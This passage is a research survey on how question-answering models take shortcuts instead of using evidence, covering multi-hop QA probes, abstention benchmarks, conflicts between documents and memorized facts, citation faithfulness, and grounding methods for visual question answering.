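If the correct answer is "Ronald Shusett" and the model answers "Shusett", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The reported score is the average F1 over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same formula, with sentences in place of words, scores the supporting facts.

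Yang and colleagues trained their model to predict the labels as a second task. The model read all ten paragraphs, answered the question, and estimated for each sentence whether it was a supporting fact. Its F1 was 56.2 without the second task and 58.3 with it. When the model received only the supporting facts, it scored 67.0, almost 11 points more than when the labels weren't used at all. Training on the labels therefore gave about a fifth of the improvement that came from supplying the facts themselves, and Yang and colleagues thought their way of using the labels was probably not the best one. However, the 11 points don't prove that the model combined the facts, because a handful of sentences also contains fewer wrong answers to choose from.

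### Finding both facts without connecting them

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, described how a model can answer multi-step questions without combining information from different paragraphs. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A person would take the year from one paragraph and look for it in the other. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without using the date of the Cold War. It can also pick out the Cold War paragraph, because no other paragraph mentions the Cold War. It then gets the answer and both supporting facts right without comparing the dates. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning.

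They test for this shortcut without ever showing the model both facts at once. In the example, they would remove the Cold War paragraph, ask the question, and record the model's answer and confidence. Then they would put that paragraph back, remove the one about India, and ask again. They keep the answer with the higher confidence. A model that uses the shortcut outputs "India" with high confidence the first time and an answer with lower confidence the second time, so the combined answer is "India", which is correct. They also pool the supporting facts the model selected in the two runs.

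For each question they take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on the probe. The average,

D = (1/N) Σ min(F1<sub>together</sub>, F1<sub>separate</sub>),

is the part of the ordinary score that the model can reach by disconnected reasoning, where N is the number of questions. They credit the remainder to reasoning that needs all the facts. A question with n supporting facts has 2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1 ways of dividing them into two groups, so three facts give three divisions. The probe counts the best result, since a shortcut needs to work only once.

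XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required combining both facts. A much simpler network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from combining facts, so nearly all of XLNet's apparent improvement came from disconnected reasoning. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not connect facts across paragraphs. It still scored 67.4, and its score on the probe was almost the same, as expected if the probe works.

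The probe can wrongly count an answer as disconnected when the model has already learned the missing fact. For example, a model that has learned when the Cold War began can properly connect that date with India's independence even without the paragraph. This problem matters much more for today's language models, which have memorized a great deal of Wikipedia, than it did for XLNet.

### Why correct evidence labels leave the shortcut open

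Trivedi and colleagues had trained XLNet to identify the supporting paragraphs and sentences as well as the answer, and it found the sentences with an F1 of 83.9. The 17.5 points remained after this training on correct labels.

The labels do not prevent the shortcut because a model can also find the evidence by shortcut. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the separated versions of the questions, it reached an F1 of 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences without seeing both facts together. The selectors in rationale models had a similar weakness, since they could match human labels by picking sentences that resembled the question. In HotpotQA, a model may select exactly the right sentences without having used one to find the other.

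Yang and colleagues had also introduced a joint score, which multiplies the precision for the answer by the precision for the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. It penalises a model that answers correctly but selects the wrong sentences as evidence, but not one that finds the answer and the evidence separately. XLNet scored 14 points higher than the simpler network on a joint score for answers and paragraphs, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts.

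### Making the model notice a missing fact

Trivedi and colleagues base their remedy on how models respond when a supporting paragraph is removed. Without the Cold War paragraph, a model that reasons disconnectedly still finds India and takes its second fact from the next best paragraph about the start of a war, perhaps one dated 1950. A model that compares the dates would detect that 1950 and 1947 don't match.

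They therefore turn each question into three versions. Two each lack one of the supporting facts. The third has both facts but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so that the length of the text doesn't reveal which version is sufficient. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough information, and its answer earns credit only if all three judgements are right, so a model that always predicts "insufficient" scores zero.

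To test how well disconnected reasoning could do on the transformed questions, the researchers trained XLNet specifically to use it. The model scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the transformed ones. The stricter scoring doesn't seem to explain the drop, because scores barely fell when the researchers required correct results on three copies of a question, each missing a different irrelevant paragraph.

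These 19 points describe the dataset, not an improvement in a model. They show that the shortcut yields a lower score on the new questions, which should make models less likely to learn it in training, but Trivedi and colleagues did not train a model on those questions and then test it with the original probe. A model can still score 40.7 with the shortcut, by checking for each fact separately and never relating the two.

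### Later methods on the same probe

Two later papers do compare models on the original probe. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) tests evidence labels more directly than the other. It compares FiD, a model trained to write only the answer, with Path-FiD, a version trained to write the titles of the supporting passages and the numbers of the supporting sentences before the answer. The paper's own model, SeqGraph, is trained to write the same output as Path-FiD, but also receives a graph of the links between passages.

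Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, started with models that already learned from evidence labels and tried to remove the effect of the shortcut. During training, their method also runs the model on altered inputs, which either keep one paragraph and replace the others with unrelated text, or randomly corrupt that paragraph. It adds the scores from these inputs to those from the full input, then compares the total with the label. The altered inputs are meant to account for whatever the model can predict from separate facts, and the method drops them at test time.

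| Model | Training | Ordinary F1 | F1 with the facts separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, base size | Answer only | 75.2 | 51.1 |
| | Evidence, then answer (Path-FiD) | 75.7 | 45.5 |
| | Evidence and links (SeqGraph) | 77.6 | 44.7 |
| FiD, large size | Answer only | 79.4 | 53.5 |
| | Evidence, then answer (Path-FiD) | 79.0 | 48.8 |
| | Evidence and links (SeqGraph) | 81.6 | 45.7 |
| BERT | Standard | 74.2 | 47.5 |
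| | Shortcut subtracted | 74.0 | 45.5 |
| XLNet | Standard | 76.2 | 50.3 |
| | Shortcut subtracted | 75.9 | 49.8 |
| DFGN | Standard | 71.7 | 44.5 |
| | Shortcut subtracted | 73.3 | 48.3 |
| HGN | Standard | 73.3 | 47.0 |
| | Shortcut subtracted | 70.9 | 41.1 |

Writing the evidence first lowered the score on separated facts by about five points and left the ordinary score almost unchanged. This modestly supports grounding supervision. Path-FiD may benefit from writing its answer after the evidence, because it can build on what it has written, whereas the original HotpotQA model did the two tasks in parallel. However, the lower score may only mean that a model trained to name two supporting passages performs badly when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues guarded against this by also testing after a little training on the altered inputs.

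Evidence improved answers much more on MuSiQue, a dataset filtered to leave fewer shortcuts, than on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, writing out the supporting titles and the answers to the intermediate steps raised F1 from 40.0 to 44.9 for the base model and from 46.7 to 53.9 for the large one. The corresponding changes on HotpotQA were +0.5 and −0.4. Labels may have little effect on ordinary accuracy where a shortcut already works, but the MuSiQue labels also contained more information, which could explain some of the difference.

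The subtraction method was less consistent. It helped HGN most, but lowered ordinary F1 by 2.4 points, and it made DFGN rely more on separate facts. With BERT, it lowered the probe score for supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6, but the score for answers fell only from 47.5 to 45.5. Evidence selection can evidently improve considerably without a similar improvement in the answers.

Ramesh and colleagues also give an example in which one model got only the answer right and another got only the evidence right. The question asks which creature of American folklore became notorious in 1964, and the answer is the Dewey Lake Monster. Path-FiD answered correctly but cited a passage about the wrong sea monster, while SeqGraph cited exactly the right sentences but answered "Bigfoot".

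### Current language models with a fact missing

Reasoning models now have much less trouble finding the necessary facts among other text. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that on MuSiQue and a set of news questions, models that reason at length before answering did as well with many irrelevant documents added as with only the necessary ones. In 2018, adding irrelevant documents had made a large difference. In the same 2026 paper, the position of the least noticeable fact limited how well models without such reasoning did.

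Testing how models handle a missing fact is harder, because they may remember the fact from training. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang et al., 2025) avoids this problem by using news generated by a language model about fictional people and events, so models can't fill in a missing article from memory. Each question has seven options, one of which is that the articles don't provide enough information to answer. When an article containing a necessary fact was left out, the models tested often chose an answer anyway, apparently by using shortcuts.

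*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across 20 datasets, including MuSiQue, with models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Versions trained for reasoning declined 24% less often on average when they should have, and sometimes invented the missing information. Training that rewards right answers does little to teach a model to decline when it can't find one.

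When asked directly whether the evidence is sufficient, models make the opposite error of rejecting complete evidence. In *IterCOMP* (2026), models received the answers to all of a question's intermediate steps, or only to the earlier ones, and judged whether the question was answerable. GPT-4o was right 97.8% of the time when a step was missing but only 74.0% when none was. For Llama 3.1 8B on four-step questions, the figures were 96.5% and 47.3%. A test using only incomplete evidence would have made both models look excellent. To avoid this problem, Trivedi and colleagues gave credit only when a model judged all versions of a question correctly.

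Even when a model answers a complete question correctly, it may not have followed the expected steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) shows that models can answer two-step questions in English correctly without explicitly identifying the bridge entity. They may have identified the entity internally, so this result alone doesn't establish that they used a shortcut.

### Training on incomplete evidence

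Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, turned the idea of the missing fact into a training method. They used supporting-fact labels to build four contexts for each question: one with no useful evidence, one with part of it, one with just enough, and one with more than enough. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the others. For each context i, a score s<sub>i</sub> measures how much the model prefers answering to abstaining, as a difference of log-probabilities. Counting from zero, the partial context is 1 and the sufficient one is 2, and part of the penalty is

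L = max(0, s<sub>1</sub> + m) + max(0, m − s<sub>2</sub>).

This is zero only if the model scores abstaining at least a margin m above answering when a fact is missing, and answering at least m above abstaining when the fact is present.

Sato and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. On new questions with insufficient evidence, a version trained only on answerable examples gave unsupported answers 77.8% of the time, and the new method reduced this to 9.5%. A simpler method that learned from the same four contexts, with a special token for refusing, got 10.1%, so most of the benefit came from the incomplete examples and little from the penalty above. When contexts mentioned the right names but lacked the bridging fact, the model still gave unsupported answers 18.0% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The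 new method also lowered F1 on ordinary questions from 66.0 to 58.4, and the model refused 23.4% of questions it could have answered. The experiment used only one model and one random seed.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of evidence labels from the effect of learning to refuse. The researchers removed one necessary document from some of the questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and trained on a version of MuSiQue that already contains unanswerable questions. They added two things to the usual reinforcement learning reward for correct responses. The first is a penalty for wrong answers, set from the model's starting performance. A model that begins with 67.8% correct and 16.2% wrong responses gains 0.162 for a correct one and loses 0.678 for a wrong one, so on an answerable question a guess has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 81% likely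 to be right. The second is a verifier that checks each reasoning step against the labelled evidence, so that training reinforces only the supported steps of a good response and penalises only the unsupported steps of a bad one.

The results below are averages over the three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B. "Correct" includes refusing an unanswerable question, and the remaining responses are needless refusals.

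| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Usual reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Usual reward, evidence check | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Penalty and evidence check | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The penalty accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers. The evidence check alone made the model less accurate overall, but adding it to the penalty cut wrong answers by a further 1.5 points and recovered 2.6 points of correct ones. The share of reasoning steps supported by the labelled evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but hardly changed when only the outcome was rewarded. This rise is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the training directly rewarded supported steps, and the answer may not depend on a supported step.

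## Answers from supplied documents and from memory

Large language models learn many facts in pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of text. When such a model receives a document and a question about it, it may have already learned the answer, so it can answer from memory and cite the document afterwards. This is a shortcut because the remembered answer usually matches the document but fails when the two differ, for instance because the document is newer.

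### One fact in three versions of a document

*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) tested models with edited evidence, such as a text that gives Albert Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead of 1879. Suppose a user supplies a short biography and asks which year of birth it gives. The table shows what a model would answer if it used only the biography or only its memory.

| Biography | Answer from the evidence | Answer from memory |
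|---|---|---|
| Original, with 1879 | 1879, citing the biography | 1879, citing the biography |
| Edited to 1889 | 1889, citing the biography | 1879, citing the biography |
| Sentence with the year removed | The biography doesn't give the year | 1879, citing the biography |

With the original document, the two answers and their citations are identical, so neither an accuracy score nor a citation check can distinguish them. An intervention test, in which the sentence is edited or removed, can distinguish them. However, an answer of 1889 shows only that the model used the biography, because a model that picks the year closest to Einstein's name would give the same answer.

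### How often models follow the document

Models available in spring 2026 usually repeated a simple false statement supplied with a question. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

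The models followed the sentence less often when they had already answered from memory and then received it as a new, conflicting source. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this condition, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the new answer for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of popular ones.

Earlier results had seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the edits. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another, which left details in the passage that still fitted the old answer, while Xie and colleagues used fluent new passages. The two groups also tested models of different generations, so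 the edits may not explain the whole difference.

Models are less likely to follow a passage that makes a false statement about how the world works than one that names the wrong film director. FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, includes passages that contradict common sense or well-known facts, as well as passages that lack the answer or support several answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of invented content, models given the contradictory passages often answer from common knowledge instead. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gave the passage's answer to only 47.5% of these questions.

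### Whether a citation supports the answer, and whether the answer depended on it

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the answer depended on that document. A model that writes an answer from memory and then looks for a matching passage can produce a correct but unfaithful citation, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

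Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and better controls. The model answered each question from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer, added them to a passage the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

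They measured the effect of the added words as

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added).

The effect was 14.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, 14.8 and 9.1 on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9 on questions about web pages. Another version of the test shows why subtracting the second probability matters. The researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of the new answers, but it had done so in 100% of the original answers, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words led the model to cite it.

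These results show that a model can cite a passage because of its wording rather than because the answer came from it, but they may overstate the problem. Once the cartoon summary contains the words, a model told to cite its passages could reasonably treat the summary as support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it applied. Their test also does not show whether the answer came from memory; testing that would require changing or removing the fact in the passages.

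### Training models to cite

The simplest way to teach a model to cite is to fine-tune it on examples. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, started from a model fine-tuned this way. Each sentence of the document has a number, and after each statement in its answer, the model writes the numbers of the sentences that support it. Because the citation comes after the statement, the model can write the statement from memory and then choose a source.

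Chuang and colleagues then added a reward based on what happens when the cited sentences are removed or kept alone. If s is the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences, the reward is

R = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E).

The reward is high when the model is likely to write the statement from the cited sentences alone but unlikely to write it without them. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 1.79. If the model can produce the fact from memory, the probability without the cited sentences might still be 0.5, and the reward is only 0.18. The reward is therefore a poor guide to which citation is best when the model doesn't need the document.

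For each statement, the researchers sampled ten possible citations, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it to the original citation. To keep the model from earning more reward just by citing more text, they added random nearby sentences to the original citations where necessary. This training raised the F1 of the citations, as judged by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations again at test time raised it to 79.1. Only the citations differed within each training pair, so the method can make a citation a better record of what the answer depends on, but it isn't designed to make the answer depend more on the document.

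Rewarding correct answers does not seem to improve citations either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. The effect of the added words differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 points, depending on the agent and dataset. The only statistically clear difference was an increase of 3.0 points for one agent. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The agents normally search in several steps, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format.

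*GRACE* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for its answers can make its reasoning less faithful to a document. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this reward raised F1 but lowered the faithfulness of the reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as scored by another language model. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised both faithfulness and F1. Faithfulness scores measure whether the steps agree with the document, so a model reasoning from memory can also score well when its memory is right.

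### Tests with edited documents after training

The most direct test would be to train a model to quote or cite its evidence and then change that evidence. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They generated several answers to each question, including some that copied sentences from the document, then filtered and ranked the answers for quality. They trained models to prefer the answers that copied, using only 365 questions and their documents.

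On FaithEval's contradictory passages, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method, which used 18,000 training examples. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 89.3% and 77.1%. On ConFiQA, another set of questions with altered facts, the Llama model scored between 80.9% and 86.8%. It also did better than the original model on unaltered documents, so it had not simply become more willing to accept false statements.

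It is harder to say how much of this came from learning to quote. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, though the researchers left these out of the test. Where the correct answer was available, they also added it to the preferred response and added wrong answers to other responses. The models therefore learned which answer to choose, as well as how to copy, from questions much like those in the test. Long and colleagues found that training changed the model's internal representation of remembered facts much more than its representation of facts from the document. They conclude that training mainly lowered the model's confidence in its memory.

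In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions from eight ordinary reading datasets, not on the test benchmark. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. For another, the reward also depended on the model's own judgement of whether the document supported its answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed true.

| Training | Ordinary reading questions | FaithEval's contradictory passages |
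|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Right answer | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Right answer and support | 57.0% | 70.4% |

Most of the improvement on FaithEval came from the reward for right answers. Some of that gain may only reflect better question answering in general, because the untrained model also did badly on ordinary questions. The reward for support raised the score by 8.6 points on the altered passages but lowered it by 5.1 on ordinary ones. Much of that loss came from DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. This method used no labels for the evidence, so it shows the value of rewarding support more than the value of marking where the support is.

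Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used evidence labels to train a search agent. The agent received a score of 1 if its answer was right and it had selected the complete set of supporting passages, and 0 otherwise. During training, their method replayed searches from saved points with a different action, and used the difference in the final score to judge the original action. A comparison agent learned from the same final score and the same number of replays, but used the replays in a simpler way.

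The researchers then altered the evidence in four ways that should change the answer: deleting a passage, or changing a relation, a value or the scope of a claim. Their agent responded correctly 69.4% of the time and the comparison agent 63.8%. When an edit only reworded the evidence, their agent kept the right answer 92.2% of the time. It still had difficulty with changes of scope. For example, it read that not all of six sensors had passed a test and concluded that some had, although possibly none had. Since both agents received the same reward for complete evidence, the 5.6-point difference measures the benefit of judging individual actions better, not the contribution of the evidence labels.

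Together, these comparisons show that training can make a model follow an altered document much more often. They don't show whether correct evidence labels cause the increase, because none of them varies only the labels and then tests the models on altered documents.

### KnowledgeLess Language Models

Another approach reduces what the model memorizes. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names in the pretraining text with placeholders. A sentence about Einstein's birth might become "PERSON74 was born in 1879". Each name keeps its placeholder throughout a document, so the model can follow who did what, but the number is not tied to Einstein in other documents. Dates and quantities were kept. The software that finds names missed an estimated 10 to 13% of them.

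At test time, the same software replaces the names in the question and the document, the model answers with placeholders where necessary, and the software puts the real names back. The method is meant to make the model less able to answer from memory instead of the document, but it does not show the model which sentence holds the evidence.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. Without a document, a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.7% of questions on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and 33.4% on SQuAD. The model trained without names correctly answered 3.9% and 1.8%. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, because its questions replaced names with labels such as "PERSON74", which don't identify anyone without a document. But the researchers report the same average, 2.9%,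 for a test in which the questions kept their real names.

The model without names did better than its counterpart when both were given documents. For this test, the researchers trained another pair of models on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and supplied five passages from a Wikipedia search with each question. The model without names was 44.9% accurate on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7% for the other model, and 63.4% accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8%. These are relative gains of 26% and 20%. The gain on FEVER was about 6%, from 79.6% to 84.2%.

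The model without names had a larger advantage when the search missed the right passage. Its F1 was then 62.7, compared with 54.3 for the standard model. When the search found the passage, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. In another test, cutting the evidence short lowered the score of the model without names by 5.9 points and the standard model's by 8.9. Adding irrelevant or misleading sentences lowered them by 9.4 and 12.7 points, respectively. The model without names also declined to answer more often, 23% of the time compared with 14%, but this rate alone doesn't show whether it declined the right questions.

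Random damage to the training text did not have the same effect. Replacing random words raised accuracy on Natural Questions only to 36.9%, and swapping names for others of the same type raised it only to 38.1%. Given these controls, consistent placeholders probably matter. The next table suggests it is less clear that forgetting improves the use of documents.

| Pretraining | Average score with evidence | Average score from memory |
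|---|---|---|
| All names kept | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| All names kept, then further training with names replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

Further training of a standard model produced about three quarters of the improvement with evidence, and the model kept most of its factual recall. Replacing half the names with placeholders from the start removed much more recall but helped far less. Practice with placeholders may matter more than the loss of memory, although the further training also gave the standard model more text to learn from. The exact averages call for some caution because the four scores that the paper lists elsewhere for the same standard model average 50.6, not 43.1.

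The model's main drawback is that it is almost useless for factual questions when no document is available or the search fails. It also works best if software replaces the names in every question and document. On FEVER, leaving the real names in lowered its score from 93.8 to 89.6. The largest models had three billion parameters, and the longest training run used 20 billion tokens, very few by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned the models separately for each benchmark.

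Cohen and colleagues did not test their models on documents with an edited fact. A model given only "PERSON74" should have no learned association favoring 1879 over 1889, so it would probably answer with the edited fact. But it can still learn facts that don't depend on names, such as how water behaves when heated, and these could conflict with a document.

Ponkshe and colleagues did run such a test on a related method. They inserted search queries and retrieved passages into the pretraining text and trained the model to predict the original text and the queries, but not the retrieved passages. The model could use a retrieved fact to predict the next words without memorising it. When given a passage, the resulting models shifted more strongly towards the value it supported than models trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. This happened both when the value was true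 and when the passage had been edited to support a false one, such as 1889. Without a passage, they answered fewer questions correctly, so here too the models that made more use of documents remembered fewer facts.

### When using memory is a fault

A model is wrong to answer from memory when the user wants to know what a particular document says. An employee who asks how many days of leave their company allows needs the number in its policy, even if most companies allow a different number. Memory is useful when the user wants the truth and the document may be wrong. For example, if a document misprints the year Einstein was born, a model that remembers it can still answer 1879.

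Models do not always adjust to this difference. When Jeripity Venkata told them to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Training a model to trust documents could make this error more common. FaithEval counts accepting a false passage as success, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is more truthful in general. Long and colleagues warn that a model trained to copy can reproduce errors in its sources.

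Memory can also protect a model from misleading text. A model that has memorized that Super Bowl 50 took place at Levi's Stadium can reject the added sentence about Chicago without detecting that the sentence describes a different event. Passing that test on a famous fact is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading for large language models than it was for the small models of 2017.

When a supplied document conflicts with a model's memory, the most useful response may be to give both answers, for example that the biography gives Einstein's birth year as 1889 but he was born in 1879. This uses the document and warns the user about the error. A test that accepts only "1889" as the whole answer would mark this response wrong.

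## Image questions with changed answer frequencies

VQA-CP ("changing priors"), the shifted test from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranges the questions of VQA v2 so that the answer frequencies a model learns in training mislead it at test time. HINT and SCR, the two gradient methods that use human evidence, raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues later obtained the same gains using the wrong image regions, so these gains are no longer good evidence for grounding supervision.

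### How VQA-CP changes the frequencies

VQA v2 assigns each question to one of 65 types according to its first few words, such as "what color is the". VQA-CP combines the training and validation questions from VQA v2 and groups those with the same type and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog is in another. A greedy procedure assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, so that 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. The split has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and it does not deliberately change the kind of images.

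A model that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should score zero on this test. It scores 8.8% because annotators sometimes disagreed. On VQA v2, it scores 32.1%. Models that use the image also did badly. MCB, which won a public competition on questions about images in 2016, scored 59.7% with VQA v2 for both training and testing, and 36.3% with VQA-CP for both. SAN, another widely used model, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%.

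### How HINT and SCR use human evidence

Both methods start from UpDn, a standard model at the time. An object detector proposes up to 36 regions of the image and describes each with 2,048 numbers. UpDn weights the regions by attention, combines them with the question, and scores every answer on a fixed list.

The obvious way to teach such a model where to look is to train its attention on human data. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this first and found that it had no effect on VQA-CP, where the model scored 39.4% with the training and 39.5% without it. Their explanation is that attention comes early in the network, so later layers can receive the right region and still answer from the wording of the question. They therefore trained the sensitivity of the answer to each region. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*,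 define this sensitivity as

S(a, v<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂v<sub>i,k</sub>,

where a is an answer, v<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers describing region i, and k runs through that list. Each term measures how fast the model's score for the answer would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. HINT uses nearly the same quantity.

Sensitivity shows what the answer depends on better than attention does, but only roughly. Selvaraju and colleagues hid regions one at a time and ranked them by how much the answer's score changed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking by sensitivity and 0.10 with the ranking by attention. Positive and negative terms in the sensitivity sum can also cancel, so a region that matters can have a sensitivity near zero.

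The human evidence for HINT comes from an experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The parts they sharpened form an attention map, and such maps exist for about 6% of the data. HINT turns each map into one score per region,

s = E<sub>in</sub> / (E<sub>in</sub> + E<sub>out</sub>),

where E<sub>in</sub> is the average human attention inside the region's box and E<sub>out</sub> the average outside it. It then looks for pairs of regions that the human scores and the model's sensitivities put in a different order. The loss is

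L<sub>HINT</sub> = Σ |S(a, v<sub>j</sub>) − S(a, v<sub>i</sub>)| + λL<sub>answer</sub>,

where a is the correct answer, the sum runs over the misordered pairs, and L<sub>answer</sub> is the usual penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose the question is what room the picture shows, the answer is "bathroom", and the detector has found a sink, a towel and a window. The human scores for these objects are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks the sink below both the towel and the window, so HINT adds a penalty of 0.2 for the sink and towel and 0.1 for the sink and window. The towel and window are in the right order, so that pair adds no penalty.

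SCR needs only a short list of objects, at least one of which should be important, rather than the full human ranking. The main experiments used lists of six. Wu and Mooney made each list from the attention maps or from one-sentence explanations that people had written to justify their answers. Software picked out the nouns in each explanation and matched them with the detected objects.

One of SCR's penalties applies when an object outside the list influences the correct answer more than the listed objects do:

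L<sub>infl</sub> = min<sub>i in list</sub> Σ<sub>j not in list</sub> max(0, S(a, v<sub>j</sub>) − S(a, v<sub>i</sub>)).

Because of the minimum, one listed object with enough influence makes the penalty zero. If the list contains the sink and the towel, the penalty in the example is zero because the towel has more influence than the window.

The other penalty deals with wrong answers. Bedrooms are much more common than bathrooms in the VQA-CP training data, so a model may look at the sink and still answer "bedroom". Wu and Mooney take up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one and compare their sensitivity to v*, the listed object that comes out best in the first penalty:

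L<sub>crit</sub> = Σ<sub>b</sub> w(b) [S(b, v*) − S(a, v*)].

Here b is a wrong answer, and the weight w(b) is small if b means nearly the same as the correct answer, such as "cattle" when the correct answer is "cow". In the example, v* is the towel. If the sensitivity of "bedroom" to the towel is 0.4 and that of "bathroom" is 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 times the weight. Training reduces the penalty by making the towel count less for "bedroom" or more for "bathroom".

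In Wu and Mooney's comparison, UpDn scored 39.7% on the VQA-CP test, HINT 47.7% and SCR with written explanations 49.5%. Two results already suggested that the human evidence was not responsible for most of the improvement. SCR reached 48.5% with lists made only from the nouns in the question and its answer, although these lists contained little more than half of the objects in the lists made from human evidence. HINT gained about five points with attention maps for 1.5% of the data.

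### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha and colleagues ran the wrong-evidence controls described earlier, using irrelevant and random regions. They started each version from a trained UpDn model, trained it further on the questions that have human evidence, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model | Regions used in training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
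|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | none | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT | human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| | irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| | random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| | random, new on each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR | human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| | irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| | random, fixed | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| | random, new on each pass | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

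On the VQA-CP test, the versions of each method differ by at most 0.2 points, and all score 8 to 9 points above UpDn. The version with new random numbers on each pass gained this much even though it had no consistent region to learn.

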